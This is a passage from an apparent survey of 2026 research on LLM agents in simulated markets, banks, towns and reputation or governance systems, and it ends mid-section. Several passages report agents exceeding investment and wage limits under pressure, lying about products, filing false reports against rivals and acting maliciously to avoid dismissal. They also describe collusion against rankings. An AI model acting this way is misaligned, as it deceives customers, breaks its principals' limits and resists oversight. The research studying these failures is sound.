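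The market's rules help to explain this. If customers see all five prices, the cheapest firm gets every sale, even if the other four set sensible prices. The paper's profit formula also deducts a daily tax of 5 per cent of a firm's cash. Under that formula, a firm that bought and sold nothing would be bankrupt after 51 days, compared with about 250 days without the tax. Firms can therefore fail without ever selling below cost, and the bankruptcy rate partly reflects how much the rules penalize firms that don't have the lowest price. The rules can't explain the differences between the three models, because they were the same for all of them.

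Karten and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results over many practice rounds. During training, firm survival rose from 21 to 87 per cent, and prices stayed near $2. Survival among untrained competitors in the same market rose from zero to 68 per cent. A firm that refuses to join a price war can apparently protect its rivals as well as itself. But the practice rounds lasted 32 days instead of 365, and the competitors were fixed copies of the untrained model, so they could not learn to exploit the trained firm's restraint.

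### Runs on a bank that could have survived

In The Crash, firms fail because they compete too hard. Agents can also bring down an institution that all of them would rather keep. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven models in three situations where everyone does well as long as enough participants cooperate. Each model played every version five times, filling all the roles itself, for a total of 35 runs per version.

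In the first situation, 15 depositors each have about one unit of money in a bank. In each of 12 rounds, they can withdraw it or leave it, and a unit left until the end pays 1.114. The bank holds 1.125 units in cash and the rest in assets that return 1.131 per unit at maturity but only 0.85 if sold early. Once the cash is gone, the bank must pay each withdrawn unit by selling assets that would have been worth 1.131/0.85, or about 1.33, at maturity. This cancels a debt of only 1.114, so the bank loses about 0.22 units on each one. Its safety margin runs out after 8.48 units of withdrawals, so it can survive eight average depositors leaving but not nine.

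If the bank fails just past that point, the remaining depositors get about 0.84 each. A depositor can withdraw and get 1 for certain, or wait and get either 1.114 or 0.84, so it should withdraw if it puts the chance of failure above roughly 41 per cent. Withdrawing can therefore be reasonable for a depositor that fears a failure, but it gives the other depositors more reason to fear one.

The bank failed in 27 of 35 runs. In the second situation, eight creditors decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets mature later. The borrower defaulted in 29 of 35 runs, usually before its first assets had matured. It has very little room for error because, under the paper's rules, it becomes insolvent immediately if both of the creditors whose loans fall due in the first round ask for their money. The third situation, a crowdfunding campaign that needs 14 pledges from 15 backers,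 failed in only 8 runs. Backers of a failed campaign get their money back, so one backer's hesitation does not cause the others to lose what they put in.

No model was reliable everywhere. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept the bank open in all five runs and let the borrower default in all five.

Fu and colleagues then tested three ways for participants to make binding promises to stay. The bank, borrower or founder could pay for the promises or request them without payment, or the participants could form their own coalition. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 35.

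| Outcome | No promises | Paid promises | Unpaid agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank survives | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Borrower repays | 6 | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Project launches | 27 | 34 | 30 | 30 |

Payment worked less well than the alternatives for the bank and the borrower, partly because a promised payment is another debt. It produced the most crowdfunding launches, but they came later, in round 3.3 on average, compared with 1.3 for coalitions. Fu and colleagues conclude that broad commitment has to form early, before fear becomes self-reinforcing. Of the runs where more than 45 per cent of the money was committed within three rounds, 82 per cent succeeded, compared with 37 per cent of those where 10 per cent or less was committed.

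Confidence may explain only part of that difference. The software blocks withdrawals by anyone who has promised to stay, and as long as at least 6.52 of the bank's 15 units (43 per cent) are locked in, withdrawals can't make it insolvent, whatever the other depositors believe. Beliefs seem to have changed too. Depositors outside the coalition put their chance of withdrawing at about 20 per cent per round, while in simulations without promises the figure rose towards 53 per cent.

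### A town where money stopped moving

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a third kind of economic failure, distinct from price wars and panics. The study put 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents work shifts, buy food and talk to one another, and some own businesses and can set prices and wages. There were 91 runs, most of them two simulated weeks long. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B in 73 runs and on gpt-oss-20b in 18.

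A ledger tracks every rupee. Money enters the town only through tourists and a government account, and leaves only through that account. The recorded total matched the agents' balances exactly at all 41,328 hourly checks. The ledger let Regmi and colleagues follow extra money through the town and see where it stopped.

Regmi and colleagues compared runs in which tourists arrived at very different rates. With 12 times as many tourists, businesses took in 4.62 times as much money. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each of them earned 3.07 times as much. Total wages rose by only 3 per cent, which could be chance, so the share of revenue that went to workers fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Owners changed the price of about 0.3 per cent of the 3,981 items on their menus. Money given directly to agents barely circulated either. Twenty randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each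 and still had 96.7 per cent of it 13 days later.

The cause seems to be inaction. In a typical run, agents set a price about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions, and nothing prompted owners to reconsider wages when trade boomed. Regmi and colleagues did not test whether a simple reminder would have changed this. They also note that the way they designed the menus is part of the reason the menus hardly changed.

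The businesses in this town prospered, but spending on wages barely followed revenue. This matters for coupling because a breach that lowers revenue would shrink the security budget only if spending followed revenue. Agents that run a marketplace in the same way might leave security spending unchanged after a bad month, which would weaken the loop between breaches and security budgets, at least until the money ran out.

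The town simulation also shows that short experiments can mislead. After two weeks, the correlation between the agents' initial and final wealth rankings was 0.964, so the ranking looked almost fixed. The correlation was 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26, although only four runs lasted 12 weeks and only one lasted 26. Most of these simulations are too short to reveal a feedback loop that takes months to worsen the original failure.

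### Does cheating drive trade away?

When some sellers commit fraud, honest sellers may lose sales because buyers who have lost money stop buying altogether, or gain sales because those buyers move to sellers they trust. To find out which happens, an experimenter has to compare honest sellers' sales before and after the fraud starts.

In The Lemon Market, the second market in Agent Bazaar, twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest operator controls none, three, six or nine of the sellers. The operator's cars are all in poor condition, regardless of how it describes them. When bad reviews lower the reputation of one of its identities below 0.3, the operator replaces that identity with a new one that starts at 0.8. Gemini 3 Flash plays all the sellers, and three models take turns as the buyers. Each version has three runs.

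With three false sellers, the operator took less than 5 per cent of all revenue. With nine of the 12 sellers, it took 10 to 17 per cent, depending on the buyers' model. The number of bids fell from about 10 to 6 per round, but the false sellers replaced honest ones, whose number fell from nine to three, so the drop in bids does not by itself show that fraud shrank the market. If bids divide roughly as revenue does, each honest seller attracted about 1.1 bids per round when there were three false sellers and about 1.7 when there were nine. The remaining honest sellers may therefore have gained business, while buyers had fewer good cars to choose from. Adding false sellers to a fixed number of honest ones would show more clearly whether fraud shrinks the market.

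Buyers still lost a lot of money. Even when half the sellers were false, instructing buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller reputation brought them close to breaking even. It also cut the operator's share of revenue by about 30 per cent without reducing trade much. The training method added little here. It raised the small model's detection rate for false sellers from 88 to 92 per cent, and the trained buyer accepted only 17 to 33 per cent of honest offers.

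*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on the older model GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. There are five runs under each set of rules. Sellers choose the quality of their goods and what to claim about it, but the platform sets the prices.

| What the seller delivers and claims | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
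|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly described | $8 | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, honestly described | $3 | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, described as high | $8 | $6 | −$4 |

When ratings were the only safeguard, sellers misdescribed 46 of the 357 items they sold per run. These lies brought in $275 of the sellers' total profit of $1,234 and cost the buyers $183. Buyers could see the resulting ratings and could in principle have avoided the liars.

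Every item offered was sold in every run. Buyers had $600 to spend each round, while all the goods together cost about $240. Bad ratings therefore didn't reduce dishonest sellers' sales, and honest sellers couldn't lose sales to them. Deception affected income only through the price of the misrepresented item, not through ratings or buyers' choices. Lei and colleagues explain that they deliberately gave buyers ample money to isolate sellers' behavior, and left scarce demand to a later experiment. For now, the simulation cannot show whether cheating harms other sellers.

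Lei and colleagues also tested a "truth warrant", which lets a seller back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. The seller loses the deposit if a buyer pays $1 to challenge the claim and is right. Misdescribed sales fell from 46 to 14 per run, and sellers' total profit rose to $1,625. Everything offered sold with or without warrants, so the increase in sales must come from sellers offering more goods, although the paper suggests that it shows buyers responding to warrants. Sellers earned the full $6 on each of the 14 remaining misdescribed sales, so nobody lost a deposit over them, either because the item had no warrant or because no buyer challenged it.

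The clearest evidence that expected fraud can stop trade comes from *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026). In its simulated markets, as in a car repair shop, the expert knows whether the customer's problem is big or small, and the customer doesn't. Four experts and four customers, all running on GPT-5.1, met once in each of 50 markets per condition. When there were no rules against cheating and the experts had no instructions about their goals, they planned to give every customer the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. No customer approached them, so no trade took place.

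When the same participants met for 16 rounds, prices fell and almost all customers took part from the fourth round on, even though the experts kept cheating. The prospect of fraud therefore stopped trade at first, and later made it cheaper and less useful. All the experts in each market had the same instructions, so the experiment did not test whether an honest expert would lose customers because another expert cheated.

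### Economic pressure and broken rules

None of these markets allow lower income to weaken later security or oversight. Firms in The Crash choose only prices and stock. Lei and colleagues give every seller a new $18 each round regardless of its losses. Depositors in the simulated bank can stay, leave or make promises, and the town has no thieves to guard against. Because the designs exclude any effect of income on security, the results are not evidence against one.

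Experiments on single agents do test part of that path. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, gave eight models economic jobs for 30 periods. The performance target rose every ten periods in one version and stayed constant in an otherwise identical one. With a constant target, agents that managed investments or set wages never broke a rule. With a rising target, the investing agents complied for the first ten periods. After that, no permitted trade could meet the target, and they broke a limit on risky holdings in 87.5 per cent of decisions on average. In the wage task, the final target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320, and five of the eight models paid illegal wages. In a third task, on an online platform, rising targets made practically no difference.

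This is good evidence that economic pressure can cause an agent to exceed its authority, which counts as a security failure here. The pressure can be hard to detect because nobody has to suggest the violation. In a separate test, all eight models refused a direct request to exceed the investment limit, but two of them exceeded it more than 90 per cent of the time when given only a target for returns. However, the experiment tested a demanding target rather than a fall in income, and no owner in it cut spending on safeguards.

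The threat of being shut down has a similar effect. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), agents earn points by choosing which internet memes to post. Telling them that they had to earn enough to stay in the game raised the share of harmful memes by about 15 percentage points on average across ten models. The increase appeared in the first round and did not grow as losses built up, so the agents were responding to the rule and not to their falling income. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), four models prepared a company's accounts, knowing that repeated company losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported correctly in two profitable years, and the paper describes malicious actions to avoid dismissal in the three loss-making years that followed.

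*BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a marketplace where agents buy and sell for consumers. Under deadline pressure, the share of agreed deals that went through without a linked failure rose from 30.7 to 34.7 per cent, although most of the gain came from one of three versions of the market. Adversarial instructions lowered the share to 21.7 per cent.

Lei and colleagues also sent their sellers messages about higher fees, a price war or an urgent debt. With ratings as the only safeguard, these sellers lied 7 to 10 times per run, compared with 46 times in the market without such messages. The sellers who received the messages could also talk to one another, unlike those in the other market, so the difference cannot be attributed to the messages alone. The messages also did not change the sellers' actual costs or budgets, so the experiment did not test the effect of real financial pressure.

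A market experiment could test the missing link. Each seller would decide how much of last week's revenue to spend on checking its trading partners. The researchers would stage a break-in at half of the sellers, chosen at random, and count later break-ins at all of them. In other runs, they would also refund the victims' lost revenue. If the victims had more later break-ins than the other sellers only in the runs without refunds, the loss of income would have caused the difference.

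### Do the results come from the agents or from the set-up?

A sceptic could say that these agents do what their prompts and the market's rules lead them to do, and some details support that view. Fu and colleagues tell each model that it is "simulating the behavior of a single depositor" and that heavy withdrawals may be a sign of risk. A model trained on descriptions of bank runs may simply reproduce the pattern.

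The way depositors answer also affects the results. In every round, each depositor reports a probability of withdrawing, and the software uses it to draw the decision at random. A depositor that reports 5 per cent each time has a 46 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds. If all 15 depositors reported 7 per cent each time, expected withdrawals would be about 8.7 units, enough to make the bank fail. The reported probabilities often rose much higher than this, so the format can't explain every run. Asking depositors for a yes or no instead, which Fu and colleagues list as a further check, would show how many runs it does explain.

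Small changes to the prompt can also reverse a result, even when the model and market stay the same. In the repeated market of Erlei and Meub, reputation appeared to harm or help customers depending on the goal given to the experts. When experts were told to maximise their own payoff, letting customers recognise individual experts reduced customers' total earnings from $160 to $55. When experts were given no goal, recognition raised customers' earnings from $103 to $184.

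The researchers took different steps to make their results credible. Fu and colleagues reran their experiments with four of the models under easier and harder conditions. Without promises, the bank survived only 3 of 20 runs even with higher returns and more cash, so its fragility does not depend on one choice of numbers. Ling and colleagues took their limits from real laws and regulations. Regmi and colleagues had a second program recompute their results from the raw records. This check and the ledger make it very unlikely that the missing wages are an accounting error, but they can't show that agents running real shops would also leave wages alone. When Regmi and colleagues replaced the AI model, median wealth fell by 23 per cent and every other outcome they compared also changed, so even the size of the problem may differ with another model.

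Comparisons with people give mixed results. The agents in the town spent 3 to 4 per cent of their windfall, whereas human households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent. Erlei and Meub compared their markets with a 2011 laboratory experiment on human subjects. The agents traded more often and at lower prices, but a few sellers attracted most of the customers, and rules that had helped people sometimes made matters worse. Lei and colleagues point out that their sellers lied under a rating system and lied less with warrants, as in an earlier experiment with human buyers. However, the sellers in the earlier experiment were also language models, so the two results are not fully independent.

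However, simulated agents need to behave like people only when they stand in for a human economy. Deployed agent marketplaces will also consist of language models following prompts, so they will be sensitive to prompts too. The weakness of these studies is that nobody has checked their prompts, budgets and rules against those of working marketplaces. The agents in The Crash can't borrow money, improve their product or ask their owner for help, and any of these might prevent a bankruptcy. Karten and colleagues expect the complexity of real markets to make failures worse, but they don't test this.

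A marketplace could test whether a simulation predicts how its sellers will respond to a fee increase. Before raising its fees, it would simulate the change with the models and instructions its sellers use and publish how many sellers it expected to leave. Three months later, it would count how many had left.

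## Tests of rules meant to stop failures from spreading

A rule that blocks one failure also tests whether that failure was causing others. Suppose that half of a group of similar marketplaces, chosen at random, start checking sellers' identities. If break-ins then fall at those marketplaces and not at the others, the checks prevented them, most likely by keeping out impostors. But the checks might also scare off hackers who never use a false name, in which case the drop would overstate the harm that impostors do. If break-ins don't fall, either impostors cause few of them or the checks failed to keep impostors out. The sandboxing result from the AgentWorm experiment is unusually clear. Discarding all changes after each session stopped the worm, so the worm needed those changes to spread.

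Most tests of rules for agent networks measure whether a rule reduces the failure it targets. They rarely check whether it also reduces other kinds of failure.

### Ranking agents by use and by results

A fraudster with several identities can make them hire one another until they look popular. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking rule, AgentRank-UC, that combines how often other agents use an agent with how well it performs. Each buyer reports how many jobs it gave to each seller and how they turned out, and older jobs gradually count for less. The rule then calculates two scores for every agent:

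x = αPᵀx + (1 − α)v  (usage)

y = βQᵀy + (1 − β)w  (competence).

In the first equation, each agent passes a share α of its score to the agents it hires, in proportion to how often it hires them (the matrix P). The rest of each score comes from a baseline v, which keeps newcomers visible. Google's original PageRank scored web pages the same way. The second equation has the same form, but in Q a job counts for more if it was successful, fast, cheap and safe. The final rank is proportional to x^p · y^(1−p), where p sets the weight of usage.

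Multiplying the scores penalises imbalance. With p at ½, an agent with four times the average usage and a quarter of the average competence scores √(4 × ¼) = 1, the same as an agent that is average in both. Averaging the two scores would have given it 2.1.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested the rule in a simulation with three types of task. Between 5 and 10 colluding identities of mediocre competence mostly hired one another for 36 rounds. The ranges in the table cover all three types.

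| Ranking method | Share of total rank held by colluders | True competence of the ten top-ranked other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 14–17% | 0.77–0.83 |
| AgentRank-UC | 11–12% | 0.81–0.85 |
| Competence only | 8–9% | 0.82–0.86 |
| Plain success rate | 6–7% | 0.87–0.88 |

AgentRank-UC had modest success, giving the colluders a share about a quarter smaller than the usage ranking did. Ignoring usage altogether worked better against this attack. The paper's other experiments had 100 agents, and among that many, 5 to 10 agents would hold 5 to 10 per cent if all ranked equally.

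The simulation also left out a harder attack on the ranking. Its colluders exaggerated how often they were hired but not how well the work went, because the program drew each result from the seller's true competence. Real colluders would presumably report every job as perfect. Krishanamachari and Rajesh recognise this threat and suggest that sellers confirm the number of jobs and that the marketplace audit 1 to 5 per cent of trading relationships per round, but the simulation includes neither. Confirmation does not help if one fraudster controls both buyer and seller. Audits look more promising, because ten colluders have 90 relationships, counting each direction separately. Even a 1 per cent audit would select at least one of these relationships in about 60 per cent of rounds, though the auditor would still have to recognise that the jobs were fake.

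The paper also proves a limit on what colluders can gain by hiring one another, but the limit is very loose. If ten of 100 agents collude and hold 8 per cent of the competence score, their share of the total rank is capped at 88 per cent, with α at PageRank's usual 0.85, p at ½ and equal baselines.

### Making lies expensive

A poor rank or rating deters a seller only if losing its reputation costs more than cheating brings in. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this choice for sellers that can abandon one identity and start again under another. Suppose a freight-data seller earns $100 a week and holds $600 in advance payments. If it would need ten weeks to win back its business under a new identity, running off with the money would cost it about $1,000 in lost income, more than the $600 it would gain. If it could rebuild in two weeks, it would lose only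 $200 and profit from cheating. Fake reviews can shorten the rebuilding time, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that they already inflate scores in ERC-8004 registries.

In this model, a better reputation gives the seller more future income to lose if it cheats, but it also leads customers to entrust the seller with more money that it could steal. A stake, which is a deposit that the seller forfeits if it cheats, can make cheating unprofitable. In the two-week case, a $500 stake would raise the cost of cheating to $700, more than the $600 the seller could gain. But honest sellers also have to tie up $500, and Gatta and colleagues point out that this expense can change how much effort those sellers put into their work.

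All this assumes that a seller responds to incentives, and an AI agent might not. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested four language models that wrote product listings in a simulated market built from real brand catalogues. In a preliminary test, 63 to 80 per cent of the claims added by models under pressure to outsell their rivals were untrue, even when the models were instructed to be honest.

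The platform in this market cannot check whether a jacket is waterproof. It observes only each seller's complaint rate D and its current reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1. After each round it deducts a penalty from the seller's reputation:

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The threshold τ, about 0.075 in the experiment, is slightly above the rate at which satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so an honest seller normally loses nothing. The constant c sets the overall severity. The factor containing λ, where λ is about 3.6, makes the penalty harsher for well-rated sellers, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers who trust a seller are less likely to complain about its lies. If c is 1 and 17.5 per cent of buyers complain, a five-star seller loses 0.46 on a scale where five stars equal 1, and drops to 2.7 stars, while a one-star seller loses 0.17. Reputation then recovers slowly, and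 a low reputation reduces sales.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 per cent under a strong flat penalty with no threshold. But the penalty alone barely changed how much the dishonest sellers lied. They changed only when the researchers also added a note to their prompt after their reputation fell, telling them that a change to their listing had hurt their score and sales and that they should undo it. With a version of the note that stayed in the prompt, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A neutral note added at the same times had no effect.

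Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest, since the note contains no mention of honesty. But it includes instructions for the seller, so some of the effect may be obedience. Yang and colleagues report that when a note appeared in every round, sellers who had lost nothing by lying became honest too. Because a reminder alone can change behaviour, the researchers showed theirs only after a seller's reputation had fallen.

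These sellers kept lying even though it reduced their income. This matters for coupling because theory assumes that such losses change behavior. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may infer on their own why their sales fell. Until they do, a marketplace can impose the penalty but has no obvious way to add the note to the prompt of someone else's agent. The penalty may still protect buyers, because dishonest sellers with one-star ratings sell less.

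### Rules as weapons

Yang and colleagues leave collusion among sellers to later work. Rivals filing false complaints together could push an honest seller over the threshold, and the formula would then hurt the best-rated sellers most.

Agents do make false accusations when they benefit from them. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated product marketing on social media, competition between chatbots, and a shared fishery. In one set of runs, half of the agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice or insecure code, neither of which involved reporting other agents. Under the first rule they tried, a single report removed an agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, this rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. The badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate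 only in the fishery, where removing an agent that overfishes leaves more fish for the others.

A rule against misconduct had therefore become a way to put competitors out of business, linking governance to economics. Ye and Steinhardt's best alternative tracks each agent's reliability over time and punishes repeated false reports more and more severely. It removed half as many good agents for the same proportion of bad agents removed.

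Pooling many agents' ratings also helps while most raters are honest. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) simulated agents that gave every honest seller the lowest possible rating. These agents did almost no damage while they were a minority. As they approached half of all raters, the system began to flag nearly every honest seller, and it failed suddenly once honest raters lost their majority. If identities are free to create, an attacker can create enough of them to form a majority. Protection against false accusations therefore depends on identity checks, and governance could fail if those checks do.

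### Separation of powers in AgentCity

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) try to design these dependencies deliberately. Agents vote on rules for particular tasks and publish them as programs on a blockchain, ordinary software carries out the work under those rules, and humans judge disputes. Every agent has a registered human owner who bears the penalties. Humans also set the rules for measuring reputation, because agents could write them to favour themselves.

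Reputation starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After each job it becomes a weighted average of its old value and a score for the work. It affects income in two ways. A bid for a job scores

0.6 × reputation × fit + 0.4 × (1 − price/budget),

where "fit" measures how well the agent's skills match the job. Pay then varies from 75 per cent of the normal rate at the lowest reputation to 125 per cent at the highest. The influence is meant to run in one direction only. Governance sets reputation and reputation affects income, but the part of the system that handles money never changes a reputation, so an agent cannot buy a better one.

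It can still do so indirectly. Suppose a penalty has cut an agent's reputation to 0.25, and its rival has 0.75 and bids 90 per cent of the budget. If both fit the job perfectly, the rival's bid scores 0.45 + 0.04 = 0.49. The penalised agent can match that only by bidding 15 per cent of the budget. After the adjustments for reputation, but before fees, it would earn about an eighth of what the rival would have earned. If the average gives the old reputation a weight of 0.9, the agent needs 11 perfect jobs to get back to 0.75. A poor owner may not be able to afford the 11 loss-making jobs that a rich owner could pay for.

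Ruan and Zhang describe a vicious circle in which a penalised agent wins less work, earns less and eventually drops out. The rule is meant to do this to persistent cheats. The circle becomes a full feedback loop if lower earnings also lead to worse conduct, for instance because the owner switches to a cheaper AI model or stops checking the work. Lower scores would then reduce the agent's reputation further. Keeping the payment software away from the reputation records would not prevent this, since each low score would accurately reflect bad work.

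AgentCity has an automatic guard that freezes an agent when its behaviour is more than two standard deviations from its usual pattern, so it can freeze an agent that has done nothing wrong. If behaviour follows a normal distribution, this will happen in about 2.3 per cent of checks on such an agent. The guard uses two separate measures, and if both must agree and their errors are independent, the figure falls to 0.05 per cent. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the errors may not be independent, because the companies that supply the measures could have trained them on the same data.

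A human panel can then lift the freeze and record it as a false alarm. The agent can work again, but others may have taken its jobs in the meantime, along with the chance to earn good scores from them. An insurance fund in the design could in principle compensate for lost income. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for shared knowledge bases, goes further in separating protection from punishment. Its rules do not count the quarantine of a faulty agent towards heavier penalties, and they let reviewers reclassify earlier violations once they have diagnosed the fault. The paper gives an informal argument for these rules but does not test them in an experiment.

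AgentCity also has to fund its own governance, using fees of 2 per cent and forfeited stakes to pay for governance work, insurance and some blockchain costs. With the default settings, Ruan and Zhang expect monthly income of $51,000 and spending of $98,700, so humans would have to adjust the settings to close the gap. If trade fell after a breach, fee income would fall too, just when disputes were likely to increase. Using forfeited stakes as revenue gives those who benefit from the fund a reason to welcome penalties.

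There are no results yet, because the main experiments were still running when Ruan and Zhang published the design. They plan 40 runs with 200 agents each, ranging from no governance to the full system. Halfway through, they will add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 with high reputations and mark one finished project as having failed its quality audit. The failed audit most resembles a false accusation, but its effect can't be isolated because all three shocks happen at once. A direct test of the vicious circle would penalise randomly chosen innocent agents, then track their income and the quality of their work for a few dozen rounds.

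### Who could impose the rules

AgentCity's rules bind only those who join. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, is organised around this limit. It sorts deployments into three tiers, based on the pair of interacting agents that shares the least governance. The table applies the tiers to the freight importer's poisoned spreadsheet.

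| Tier | Who can act | What they could do | What agents then depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | That organisation | Confine every agent that read the file | Its own monitoring |
| Federated: several organisations accept common rules | Each organisation, and the shared framework | Suspend the seller for all members | The body that runs the framework |
| Open: no central authority | Each organisation for its own agents, and groups that adopt voluntary standards | Refuse to buy from unverified sellers | Public registries and standards |

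A company can be in a different tier from the one it planned for. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers becomes a shared system as soon as a customer sends an agent instead. The framework helps locate governance failures by identifying who can act on each risk and which risks nobody can act on. It draws on published research and conversations with companies. Reid and colleagues deliberately recommend no particular controls, so they don't estimate how much any control would help.

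The International Monetary Fund has proposed a more specific control that separates an agent's decision to pay from the execution of the payment. A compromised agent could still request a transfer, but a separate system would apply spending limits and other checks before any money moved. This would weaken the link between security failures and economic harm. The nearest experimental evidence comes from the AgentWorm tests, where restricting commands prevented the damage but not the spread. A payment check may likewise protect the money but leave the agent compromised. It would also have approved the importer's original purchase of freight data, which at three dollars was within the limit.

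If many firms use the same payment checker, its failure could halt all their agents' trading at once. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, raised a similar concern in 2024 about financial firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers.

Researchers at Google DeepMind favour registered identities and stakes. Registration would weaken the link from identity to governance, because a banned account would lead to an owner who could be held liable. Stakes are supposed to make false identities expensive and fraud unprofitable. The evidence for them comes mainly from models such as Gatta and colleagues', and the size of the stake needed depends on how often cheats are caught. If a seller can steal $600 and has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, its stake must exceed $1,200 to make the theft unprofitable, even if it always forfeits the whole stake when caught.

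Stakes can be a weak barrier to false identities. In AgentCity, 50 identities would require deposits of 1,000 units each, or 50,000 in total, but an owner who withdraws them before anyone notices gets the money back. Tying up that money for a month at 10 per cent annual interest costs about 420 units. A small honest seller without savings may find it harder to raise 1,000 units than a well-funded fraudster would.

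A single registry also creates a new way for the whole market to fail. If it works 99.9 per cent of the time, it is down for almost nine hours a year, and agents that insist on checking identities cannot take on new partners then. If every purchase also needs a stake contract, a payment checker and a reputation service, each equally reliable and failing at different times, total downtime rises to about 35 hours. An intruder who can edit the registry could make any impostor look genuine to every buyer. Buyers could keep copies of recent entries for use during an outage, but a seller that the registry had just banned would still appear to be in good standing until the copies expired.

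## Measurements of agent identities, reputations and payments in use

Rules about identity and reputation work only if the records behind them are accurate. ERC-8004 registrations and x402 payments leave records on public blockchains, and three papers from 2026 examined them on a large scale. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the registries. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced payments to find out whether the money reached anyone but the payer. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted identities and payments and classified faults that developers had reported.

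| Study | Period | Coverage | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 29 January to 13 May 2026 | 173,473 identities and 155,300 feedback records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base | Read every registry entry and traced who had funded the reviewers |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million | Grouped wallets by funder and checked whether payments left the group |
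| Jin and colleagues | Registries on 3 August 2026, payments over 30 days, fault reports up to June 2026 | 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains, 11.64 million x402 payments on Base, 377 reports | Took registry totals from a public index, matched payments to known payment services, and had language models classify the reports |

### Registrations without agents

Most registered identities do not lead to a working agent. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of entries had no link to a file describing the agent, compared with 37 per cent on Base and 9 per cent on BNB Smart Chain. Only 3 to 15 per cent had a valid file that listed at least one service. The paper's abstract calls these services "live", but the count includes any listed service, whether or not it responds.

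| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
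| Median cost of one feedback record | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

An empty entry may be legitimate. Its owner may be reserving a place, and some platforms register identities for their users. One such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. However, owners who added a file after registering usually did so within a day, so older empty entries will probably stay empty.

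The number of registrations is uncertain. In August, Jin and colleagues counted 29,172 identities on Ethereum and 40,591 on Base, fewer than Xiong and colleagues had found in May. Blockchain entries are permanent, so the public index probably omits some. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a little-known tracker, later put the total at about 1.68 million, of which 12 per cent had a readable file.

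### Ratings for a fraction of a cent

The reputation registry stores individual ratings and returns a plain average for whichever reviewers the enquirer selects. It accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of

(n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to any target t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

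A buyer could ignore ratings outside the range from 0 to 100. An agent with n ratings that average m would then need n(90 − m)/10 new ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. For example, an agent with four ratings that average 80 would need four. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each blockchain needed one. Using the median rating instead of the average would prevent a single extreme rating from determining the score, but rated agents on Base have only 4.3 ratings on average. Five new ratings would outnumber an average agent's existing ratings and cost about 1.4 cents.

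The designers of ERC-8004 warn against averaging the ratings of all reviewers. They expect other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, but Xiong and colleagues report that no such services exist yet. The standard's validation registry was also unused on all three blockchains.

Even honest ratings would be hard to compare, because they measure different things. Some reviewers enter a score out of 5, others a score out of 100, and a few enter the agent's revenue in dollars. Reputation also does not carry over between blockchains. Xiong and colleagues found practically no correlation between the two scores of 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base.

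Few ratings come with evidence that the reviewer was a customer. Between 98.7 and 100 per cent of feedback records had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that x402 uses. The others may have paid another way or tried a free service, so the lack of such a payment does not prove that a rating is false.

### Tracing reviewers to a common funder

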